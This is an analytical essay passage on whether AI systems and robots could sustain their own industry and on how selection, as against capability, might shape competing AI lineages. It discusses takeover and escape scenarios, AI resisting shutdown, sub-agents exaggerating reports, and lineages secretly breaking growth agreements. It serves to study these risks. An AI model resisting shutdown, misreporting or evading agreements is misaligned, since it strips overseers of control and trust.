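Self-replication is much easier in a sea of parts, where finished components are already available. Freitas and Gilbreath's team considered an extreme case, a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to produce a duplicate of itself. An AI agent that copies its weights to a rented server is closer to this robot than to a bacterium.

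### Closure and the missing part

Engineers use "closure" for the share of its own materials, parts and assembly that a system can provide. In 1980, a NASA study group asked whether a factory on the Moon could reach full closure. The factory would start from a 100-tonne "seed", which included 12 tonnes of robots to melt lunar soil into paving slabs and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a chemical section that would extract elements from the soil, a fabrication section that would turn them into parts, and an assembly section that would build machines from the parts, including machines to expand the factory.

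The group thought the seed could produce its own mass in new equipment in about a year, but that in practice it would make only 90–96% of that mass itself. The rest would be "vitamin parts" imported from Earth, such as microchips and ball bearings, which are light but hard to make. If the imported share were 5%, the first copy would need only 5 tonnes of imports, but a factory that had grown to 100,000 tonnes would need 5,000 tonnes to double again.

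A part that the system cannot make can limit growth far out of proportion to its small share. Suppose an economy has ten machine plants and one chip plant. Each machine plant can build one new plant of any kind per year, and the chip plant can make chips for ten new plants per year. If the economy keeps the same proportions, it grows by 10/11, or 91%, each year. The table compares this with cases in which chips are harder to make, each starting with 11 plants in the best proportions.

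| Chip production | Growth | Plants running after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| New chip plants are as easy to build as other plants | 91% a year | About 7,100 |
| Each chip plant makes only a tenth as many chips | 50% a year | About 630 |
| No one can build another chip plant | Ten plants a year | 111 |
| No one can build another chip plant, and chips last five years | None after reaching 50 plants | 50 |

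Costly chips make growth slower but still exponential. If the economy cannot build chip plants at all, growth becomes linear and then stops, even though only one plant in eleven makes chips. If the last chip plant also failed, nothing would be running five years later.

A system can start without full closure and work towards it. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models a lunar industry that people first operate remotely and that gradually makes more of its own equipment. It would need as little as 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years, and by the end would have between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment, depending on the assumptions. AI could likewise take over today's supply chain step by step, while people filled the remaining gaps.

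### When could AI and robots sustain their own industry?

In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

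They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because robot hands lack the fine touch of human ones and the machines break down too often. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago but are still not everywhere. Their slow spread may have more to do with the thin profits in delivering lunches than with the limits of robots, though, and the profits from making more AI chips would be much larger.

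AI systems would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

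The hardest jobs to automate may also be spread across many places. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and to hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the supply chain and track the number. Such a map would be better evidence than either forecast, because even a nearly automated supply chain stops if one essential job goes undone.

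Robot production could grow fast enough for Cotra's forecast, but only if demand surges. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, though from a tiny base and mostly for research or marketing. The part closest to being a bottleneck is the precision reducer, a gear that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Each basic humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry uses any.

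Reducer production can expand, and Denain and Rivière think 5–10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. If robots lasted five years, 10 million a year would sustain a population of 50 million. If they needed major repairs every week, as Lee fears, far fewer would be working at any one time. The estimates also assume that human engineers and factory workers run production, so they don't show whether the robots could manage without people.

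### How fast could automated industry grow?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies the reasoning behind the table of plants to the American economy. It draws on government statistics about what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each one uses. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests its output, using von Neumann's method. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour but technology otherwise stays the same, and finds that physical output could double about once a year.

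His more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a growth rate of 0.788 per year for factories running at emergency levels. The doubling time is then

ln 2 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months

If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double about every 20 months. Poorer ores would make little difference, because mining is only about 1% of output. If robots were ten times as expensive and AI needed ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years at the rate factories run now.

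These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and few robots, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling every week after a series of phases that ends with atomically precise manufacturing. Binder's calculation assumes existing methods, so it does not support that speed.

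Readers of Binder's series questioned whether chip production could keep up. He replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that a bottleneck might be hidden in a larger sector of his data. The statistics cover the cost of chip factories that skilled people build and run, so they can't show whether robots could do the same work. A forum user who reposted Binder's podcast interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, argued similarly that the whole analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

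Binder thinks production could still grow rapidly if a few tasks required people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers no longer needed for the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. At one doubling a year, that would take about 4.3 years. Lee's Chilean mine suggests that the limit could come sooner, because the available workers may lack the right skills or live in the wrong place. Even if Binder is right, the larger economy would not be self-sufficient, because it would stop if its workers left.

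### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written several explanations of Landry's work, argue that self-sufficient machinery would eventually kill everyone. They call the process substrate-needs convergence, where the "substrate" is the physical material a system is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the claim to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time, and argues that it is impossible in principle to build one that is compatible with biological life.

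In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen contrasts this with instrumental convergence, in which a system seeks things like power because they help it to achieve its goals. Substrate-needs convergence does not require any system to want anything. It relies on selection from outside, which acts on hardware as well as code. The argument has four premises:

1. Machinery wears out, so self-sufficient machinery must maintain and replace its own parts.
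2. Parts and code vary, and those whose effects help to keep them in existence, or get them rebuilt, become more common.
3. No controller can track and correct all of these effects, however intelligent it is.
4. The conditions that favour machinery are lethal to people.

If all four are true, the machinery will gradually create conditions in which people cannot live, whatever goals its designers gave it.

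In a hypothetical case, some data centres use a coating that slowly releases a chemical toxic to plants. Fewer leaves and seeds clog their air filters, so these data centres break down less often. The AI that designs new data centres copies the most reliable ones, including their coating. The chemical then spreads, although nothing in the system was trying to kill plants.

### Would machine parts evolve?

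Machinery wears out, but it is less certain that its parts would evolve, because selection requires differences that later versions inherit. One critic points out that error-correcting codes can preserve information almost perfectly, and that without variation there is no natural selection. Checksums and spare copies do make accidental changes to stored files negligible.

Ellen replies that much of the variation would come from learning. A system that learns picks up patterns from its surroundings that its designers did not anticipate, and changes its code and hardware in response. This is a good answer, because a self-sufficient system could freeze its designs only for a while. Cotra expects that it would eventually need new science and technology to replace scarce materials, so it would have to change to remain self-sufficient.

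He also argues that physical parts interact with their surroundings in ways that no code describes, and that selection can act on these interactions. As with von Neumann's machine, however, a motor that happens to last longer doesn't pass on its durability if the factory builds the next one from a stored design. A worn gauge could pass its error on to later gauges, but factories already guard against this by checking gauges against a common standard. The toxic coating, by contrast, could spread because it was part of the design that the AI copied.

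In a comment on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen says the argument applies to standardised hardware. But standardised parts are also the easiest to keep identical. Ellen would no longer call AI artificial if it moved to material organised like living tissue, from proteins to cells. Cotra suggests that self-sufficient AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines might compete and evolve much as organisms do, though Ellen's definition of artificial could exclude them.

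### Could a controller correct the drift?

Ellen supports the third premise by comparing control with selection. A controller measures some effects, predicts their consequences, and acts to correct the harmful ones. Selection responds to any physical effect that helps a part persist, whether or not anyone measures it. The difference grows as the machinery becomes more complex. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs that might interact, while one with a million parts has about 500 billion.

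But a controller doesn't usually need to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking each air molecule. To keep people alive, a controller could monitor the temperature, the oxygen in the air and the main poisons, and look for the cause if any of them changed.

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) partly supports both sides. Companies adopted these chemicals as refrigerants around 1930 because they seemed safe. Until 1974, nobody realised that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. People missed this danger for more than 40 years, but they were able to correct the problem without understanding every other effect of refrigerators.

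A critic of Landry and Ellen suggests that an advanced AI could use many safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. Suppose the machinery makes a million design changes a year, and a harmful one has to pass five checks, each of which misses 1% of harmful changes. If the checks fail independently, all five miss only one harmful change in 10 billion, so even if every change were harmful, one would get through about every 10,000 years. But if the checks share a blind spot that covers one change in 100,000, ten would get through every year.

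Ellen thinks such safeguards work for things like aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what they need to protect. Self-sufficient AI would keep changing in ways the original safeguards were not designed for. This makes a shared blind spot more likely but not inevitable, since the AI could redesign its safeguards too. Ellen answers that his critics must show that the machinery's own computers could model selection pressures well enough to counteract them. That seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since critics who only doubt that control is impossible do not have to prove that it will succeed.

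An AI that foresaw the drift might also decide to resist it. The same critic compares this to India, where many Hindus refuse to eat cows although they could. An AI civilisation might similarly have a lasting rule against harming the natural world. Ellen objects that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that people and cows need nearly the same environment, and that people benefit from keeping cows. He also says that virtually all the machines would have to show restraint, because a few that did not could keep expanding. This is a serious problem if the machines are independent, but not if most of them can find and stop the few that break the rule.

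The critic concludes that Landry and Ellen have at best shown that control is impractical, not logically impossible. Ellen responds that impracticality would be reason enough to restrict AI development now. That is true, but the distinction still affects what people should do. If making self-sufficient AI safe is very difficult but possible, research might eventually achieve it, and people would need to know how long that would take. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, although its writer became less sceptical while studying it.

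### Would the Earth become lethal, and how soon?

Ellen supports the fourth premise by pointing out that chip production needs very high temperatures and toxic chemicals. Machinery also tends to last longer with little oxygen or water, because both cause corrosion. Critics have suggested that machines could move into space or live in symbiosis with people. Ellen compares the first idea to expecting every member of an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. He argues that some machines would stay and have the Earth's resources to themselves. He also doubts that people could offer anything in a symbiosis with machines that did every kind of work better.

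Machines can operate in enclosed spaces that suit them, without changes to the whole planet. Manufacturers already create extreme conditions inside furnaces and sealed chambers while the air outside stays breathable. Removing oxygen from the atmosphere to prevent rust would be far harder than sealing or painting the metal. The side effects of a very large machine industry are a more plausible danger than any attempt to make the planet suit machines.

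Heat is one such side effect. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach about 20,000 terawatts after ten years. If the energy came from nuclear power or fuel, nearly all of it would end up as extra heat, equal to about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, not counting the effect of greenhouse gases. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

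AI systems could overheat the planet without natural selection, since even identical machines that never evolved could do so if they kept multiplying. The cause would be easy to see, though, and a controller that cared about people could stop building power stations.

Selection among machine parts could take much longer. Critics have asked for an estimate, since a danger millions of years away would matter less than one within a lifetime, but Landry and Ellen have not given a convincing one. Suppose that one part in a million has a new design, which leaves 10% more successors than the others each time the machinery replaces its parts. The design would need about 145 rounds of replacement to make up half the total:

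ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 145

This takes about 725 years if parts last five years, but less than three years if the change is in software that the system updates every week. Evolving code could therefore become dangerous within a few years of self-sufficiency, but a hardware change would probably take centuries to spread unless its advantage were very large or designers adopted it deliberately.

### What would self-sufficiency change?

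Even if AI systems ran their own supply chain, the owners of the automated factories could still decide which systems got chips, as companies do now. But fewer people might have a say in that decision. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and expects an automated economy to remove much of this need. AI systems could then remain domesticated, with a small number of owners selecting them.

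If people stopped allocating the hardware, a lineage's fitness would depend on how much new industry it could build. Its factories would become part of how it reproduced, so it would no longer resemble a virus that borrows a cell's machinery. Selection would then affect the hardware as well as the software. Lineages whose robots were easy to repair, or whose chips used common materials, would tend to grow faster.

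AI systems that ran their own supply chain would also grow faster if they spent less on people. Suppose that two lineages start at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles every year, while the other spends half its output on people and doubles every 20 months. After ten years, the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 64-fold, so the second has fallen from half of the total to about 6%. Binder likewise expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive. This result requires only that lineages differ in how much they spend on people, keep those policies as they grow, and compete without limits. Because it doesn't depend on hidden side effects or drifting goals, it is a more convincing danger than substrate-needs convergence.

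Selection against employing people would probably begin only after AI systems had become self-sufficient. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep the industry going alone, and removing the people would still be disastrous for output. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Until the last stage, a lineage that kept its human workers would outgrow one that dismissed them.

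Selection against spending on people also requires competitors. A single controller of all the industry could devote half its output to people for as long as it chose, if it prevented any faster-growing competitor from starting.

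## Does selection decide which AI systems survive, or does capability?

Selection is useful as a separate explanation only where it predicts something that a ranking by capability does not. In most contests the more capable system wins, so it is hard to say what selection adds. If customers move their accelerators to the most capable model and its successors inherit that capability, selection has taken place, but a capability ranking would have predicted the same result. Capability alone would not predict the result when a lineage devotes half its output to people and falls behind a rival that does not, even though their machines are equally good.

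### Holding capability equal

Researchers can separate the effects of selection from those of capability by comparing AI lineages that do the same work equally well but acquire and use hardware differently. If successors keep these differences and the lineages' shares of hardware diverge in line with them, capability cannot be the reason.

Suppose that lineages A and B start with the same number of accelerators, and that each accelerator earns enough in a year to pay for half of another one. A reinvests everything it earns. B reinvests four-fifths and spends the rest on something else. If r is the yearly return on hardware and s is the share reinvested, a lineage grows each year by a factor of

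1 + sr

This gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for A and 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 for B. After t years, A is (1.5/1.4)^t times as large as B.

| Year | A's size | B's size | Ratio | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 58 | 29 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 837 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 24,201 | 7.9 | 89% |

Factories could hardly keep up with such growth for 30 years. But if a chip shortage reduced both growth factors by the same proportion, the ratios would stay the same.

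By the same formula, greater capability could cancel the effect. If B's return were 0.625 instead of 0.5, so that it earned 25% more from each accelerator, it would match A's growth while still spending a fifth of its income. A good new model could plausibly have a lead that large, so a single release could outweigh the difference in reinvestment for as long as the lead lasted.

However, the lead can switch between lineages. Suppose the two lineages are equally likely to have the better release each year, and that the result multiplies or divides the ratio between them by 1.3. After one year, A is as likely to be behind as ahead, but its probability of being ahead rises to about 83% after ten years and about 90% after 30. This is because the difference in reinvestment keeps adding up, while luck and temporary leads partly cancel out.

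Researchers could run a rough version of the test on open-weight models. They would pick pairs with nearly the same scores but different memory requirements or licences, and estimate two years later how much hardware was running the descendants of each. They would need many pairs, because brand and timing also affect adoption. They would also have to match the models on the work people use them for, because competitive ability depends on the setting. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a shark that beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

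### If one system wins quickly

Reinvestment matters little in a short contest. Suppose a third system starts with 1% of all accelerators and improves itself so fast that the ratio of its hardware to everyone else's doubles every month. It would hold half of the total in less than seven months (log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6). In that time, A's higher reinvestment would increase its size relative to B's by only about 4%.

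Under the Price equation, this takeover would still be selection, because one variant gained copies faster than the rest. But calling it selection would explain little, because the variant won a single contest through its capability, and no adaptation built up over generations.

Boudry thinks that feral AI would threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved so rapidly that it won before anyone could respond. He finds that very implausible, because predators and parasites rarely finish off their victims. He mentions an exception from towards the end of the last ice age, when people drove several species of large animals to extinction because the animals had no time to adapt to humans' superior intelligence and technology. Boudry replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI rather than with large, dumb animals. This is reassuring if the domesticated systems are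 about as capable as the feral ones when the contest begins, but it isn't a reason to expect that they will be.

### Compete first, spend later

Even in a long contest, a system that can plan may not have to give up its goals to keep pace. Carl Shulman argued this in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the two would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians could expand as fast as the Locusts until they reached the last accessible galaxies, and create the happy lives afterwards.

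The Eudaimonians' only handicap would be carrying extra instructions about what to do at the end. Any self-replicating space probe needs an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. The instructions might add one part in a billion to this data, and the data would be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested that they might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four light-days. Differences in the spacing of stars would affect their progress far more.

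Lineage B could follow the same policy. If it reinvested everything for 30 years before it began to spend, it would own half of the hardware at year 30, compared with 11% in the table. Its final goals would have made no difference to its growth.

But this works only if the competition ends. Shulman's race ends because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He accepted that if unclaimed resources extended without limit in every direction, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually decide who got almost all of them. Industrial competition on Earth has no obvious end. If B starts spending while A continues to reinvest, B's share begins to shrink at once, so a lineage that waits for its rivals to stop reinvesting first may never start spending.

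B's goals also have to stay the same until it begins to spend. Shulman relied on error correction to preserve them, but error correction protects files better than it protects the meaning of a goal. Suppose that each year, 1% of the systems that still have the original goals produce successors that value growth for its own sake. After 30 years, about a quarter of the lineage would value growth this way, even if those successors had grown no faster than the others. Once the others began to spend, the successors would keep growing and their share of the lineage would rise.

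Finally, a lineage must be able to keep its resources while using them for something other than growth. If attack is easier than defence, it has to keep building weapons for as long as anyone else does. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident war in space would favour defenders, and their confidence surprises him. It is also uncertain whether defenders would have the advantage on Earth, where data centres and power lines are large, fixed targets.

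### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources they could later use for many purposes.

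The assumption supports an earlier argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. The people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can do whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each group should do about as well as the AI, so the AI should end up with about 1% of the resources. If everyone can copy the best strategy, values no longer affect growth, so selection doesn't favor some values over others.

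Christiano presented this as an assumption one might make for the sake of argument. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, thought it was better described as a research goal, since people would have to work to make it true. One of his objections was that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. They could have their own AI carry it out, but an AI that deferred to its users' mistakes would compete poorly against one that did not. Christiano answered that users need not specify the strategy. They could ask an AI to gain flexible influence on their behalf and make sure they stayed in control of it. This answers the objection only if the AI can recognise what would count as staying in control when its users can't.

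Christiano also accepted that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it. He considered this a one-time loss, which would be right if B's owners set aside a fixed sum for present needs and let the rest grow at A's rate. If they instead take a fifth of the income every year, as in the table, the loss recurs every year. Another failure he named is that some people may not try to compete at all, and may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

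Some values would handicap even a perfect planner. In Carlsmith's examples, an agent may refuse to lie or steal, it may have to protect frail human bodies, or it may want to prevent suffering that the most competitive strategy involves. He also describes "locust-like" agents that use resources only to grow. If such an agent could travel 1% faster by burning a whole galaxy, it would do so and lose nothing it values, while an agent that wanted the galaxy for something else would have to weigh that loss against the extra speed.

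Carlsmith distinguishes competition with "locusts", agents that value growth itself, from ordinary arms races. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer that they both had smaller arsenals, so both gain from an agreement, whereas a locust has nothing to gain from agreeing to slow down. Better coordination could therefore end many wasteful races, but it would not remove the locusts' advantage.

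Differences in what agents are willing to risk can also decide a contest between equals. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and equally clever, and each values its own victory at 10. A values B's victory at 7, B values A's at 0, and both value mutual ruin at 0. B threatens a war that has a 40% chance of ruining both and otherwise gives each an even chance of winning. For A, fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1, less than the 7 it gets by giving in, so A gives in. A could make the same threat, but B would not yield, because fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to B and backing down is worth 0.

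Agents that want their successors to share their values must spend resources on checking those successors, and competition can favour checking less. Suppose that a lineage would double every year without checks, but only 80% of its successors would keep its values. The faithful part of the lineage then grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If light checks reduce the overall growth factor by 3% and raise the faithful share to 95%, the faithful part grows by a factor of 1.94 × 0.95 ≈ 1.84. If heavy checks reduce the overall factor by 15% and raise the share to 99.9%, the faithful part grows by a factor of only about 1.70. Light checks would thus spread the lineage's values fastest, while still allowing some drift. Over enough generations, that drift supplies new variation in values for selection to act on, which strategy-stealing was supposed to prevent.

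### What competition could wear away

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes where such a process might lead. In one scenario, minds run as software and can exchange parts. Standard modules perfected by specialists do most mental work better than a person's own faculties, so minds that buy more of them earn more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually, minds may lose the parts that made them conscious people, because those parts earn nothing. In another scenario, minds stay whole, but those that only work outcompete those that also spend time on friendship, play and art. Either process could produce a rich and technologically advanced civilisation containing little or nothing that people would value.

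Bostrom's scenarios meet the equal-capability test because the competitors can all be highly intelligent, and a ranking of their abilities would not show which ones had begun putting all their resources into growth. He considered whether art and humour might survive because they show potential partners the quality of a mind, as they may among humans, but thought that future minds could probably prove their abilities in ways that use fewer resources.

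He concluded that only a "singleton" could reliably control this kind of evolution. By that he meant a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI, a democratic world government, or even a moral code that nearly everyone shares and enforces.

Shulman's argument is the best answer to Bostrom. A mind that loves music can work without pause for as long as the competition lasts and listen to music afterwards. Bostrom's scenarios therefore depend on competition that never ends, on minds that lack patience, or on values that change during the wait. Carlsmith suggests that some of what people value may also come with competence and be impossible to remove. Consciousness, for example, might be part of any mind that can model itself and the world. If so, competition would preserve it.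 Carlsmith still thinks nobody should simply allow unrestrained competition, because it would plausibly be very bad.

### Simple replicators and clever hosts

The competitors in Bostrom's scenarios are good at their work, but selection can also favour something with no intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, which has evolved to manipulate mammals far more complex than itself. The virus, which has five genes, travels along the nerves to the brain, where it can make an animal aggressive, and enters the saliva, so a bite passes it on. It kills tens of thousands of people a year. Müller and colleagues take this as evidence that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

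Rabies suggests that something could exploit people without having a superior mind. A small program that only held users' attention or got itself reinstalled might spread in a similar way, and it could run on ordinary computers that can't run a large model. But a society that makes the effort can use its greater capability to stop a virus that defeats individual animals. A rabid dog infects fewer than two others on average, so vaccinating about 70% of dogs is enough to end an outbreak. Such campaigns have eliminated dog rabies from western Europe and the United States.

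The centre adds that an efficient self-replicating AI will eventually divert resources that people need to survive, because it uses the same resources they do. This would follow if nothing else limited the AI's growth. But a replicating program would be limited by the number of machines it could enter without being removed, much as rabies is limited by the number of animals it can infect.

An audience member asked Carlsmith whether locust-like competitors would have to be intelligent. He agreed that mindless ones were possible, since viruses kill people. But a replicator that faces clever opponents and new problems would probably need intelligence eventually. Replicators that are selected without being capable are therefore most dangerous early on, or wherever nobody is defending the hardware.

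### Two explanations of self-preservation

An AI system that resists being switched off may have reasoned that it can't achieve its goals if it is off, or it may descend from systems that stayed on longer than others. The first explanation is the instrumental convergence argument, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

Many different goals could lead to the same behaviour, as a small example shows. Suppose a system can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, staying on is better in three cases out of four. Theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues and by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares develop related ideas in more detail. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*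 disputes these theorems and their use in the argument that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power and disempower humanity. One weakness of the example is that developers don't draw goals at random, and training could make a system prefer the outcome in which it accepts being switched off.

Selection works without a goal or foresight. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer whom Boudry and Friederich quote, argues that AI systems have not gone through natural selection and so did not need to evolve a survival instinct. This is a good argument against the evolutionary explanation for current systems, but it does not refute Russell's explanation, which requires no instinct.

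The two explanations make different predictions.

| | Instrumental reasoning | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A goal, and the ability to foresee the effect of shutdown | Heritable differences in how long variants keep running |
| Time needed | None beyond a single system | Many generations |
| If shutdown would help the system's task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues |
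| If every copy restarts from the same original | Resistance can still appear | Resistance cannot build up |

A simple way to test whether a system preserves itself only to complete its tasks is to give it a task that it can complete only by being switched off, for example because a better system needs its accelerators. If so, it should accept shutdown. If it still resists, instrumental reasoning about that task doesn't explain the resistance, but selection doesn't necessarily explain it either. The model may be imitating human writing, where nearly everyone wants to stay alive.

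Records of descent would give better evidence. Boudry would call deception Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and the same standard works for self-preservation. Researchers could give the same tasks to two populations of 1,000 agents each, in which agents pass on their notes and tools. They would copy the agents that kept running longest in one population and the same number of randomly chosen agents in the other.

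Suppose that 5% of agents in both populations resist shutdown at the start, and that resistance gives a 10% advantage in the population where survival counts. After 20 generations, about 26% of agents in that population would resist, while the other population would stay near 5%, apart from chance variation. This gap would be strong evidence of selection, unless the agents had become better at their tasks in only one population. If nearly all agents in both populations resisted from the start, selection within the experiment could not be the cause.

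Reasoning and selection can also work together to make self-preservation common. One agent could reason that it should copy itself before someone deletes it, and selection could then spread the habit to agents that no longer need to work out the reason.

### One system, a few or many

How much selection explains also depends on how many independent competitors there are and who controls them.

| World | What mainly decides which systems survive | How much selection explains |
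|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | The contest that it won, then its own decisions | Very little between systems, possibly some within it |
| A few systems controlled by rivals | Capability, owners' decisions and luck | A modest part over years, more over decades |
| Many independent lineages | Heritable differences in acquiring and keeping hardware | Most of the long-run change in their shares |

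If one system dominated, there would be no rival lineages for selection to act on, but selection could continue among the system's parts. If the system gave more computing to the sub-agents that reported the best results, sub-agents that exaggerated would spread unless it checked their reports. Carlsmith notes that selection happens at many levels and asks whether a controller would have to stop all of it. He also warns that a power strong enough to prevent harmful competition could bring tyranny or stagnation. A dominant system could protect what people value from selection, but it would do so only if it cared about those things.

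If a few companies or governments each control an advanced system, their decisions can change the outcome faster than selection does. They can copy one another's methods, merge, or replace a whole line of models at once. Strategy-stealing works fairly well here, because a company that sees a rival gain from reinvesting more can erase the difference by doing the same. Selection would still somewhat affect habits that owners cannot or will not change, such as a government's spending on pensions. With only a few parties, though, an agreement to limit the race is possible.

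Selection would be a much better guide to which AI systems survive if there were many independent lineages. Boudry and Friederich cite an extreme example from Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm*. In "Robotic Park", millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory, and the winners reproduce by programming its 3D printers. Capability is one of the traits that selection favours there, since stronger and cleverer robots win more often, but even a brilliant robot would leave no descendants if it never tried to reach the printers.

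Large numbers of lineages also make the effect of small differences more predictable. If 500 lineages grew like A and 500 like B, and each had its own good and bad releases from year to year, most of the luck would cancel out. After ten years, the ratio of A to B would usually be within about 10% of 2 to 1, whereas with only one lineage of each kind, B would still be ahead about one time in six.

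Agreements would be harder to maintain among so many lineages, but one that cheated slightly would not win quickly. Suppose 1,000 equal lineages agree to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year and one secretly grows by 1.5. It would need about 100 years to become as large as the other 999 combined, or a little over eight years if each round of growth took a month. The others would have time to find and stop it, unless it was also becoming more capable than they were.
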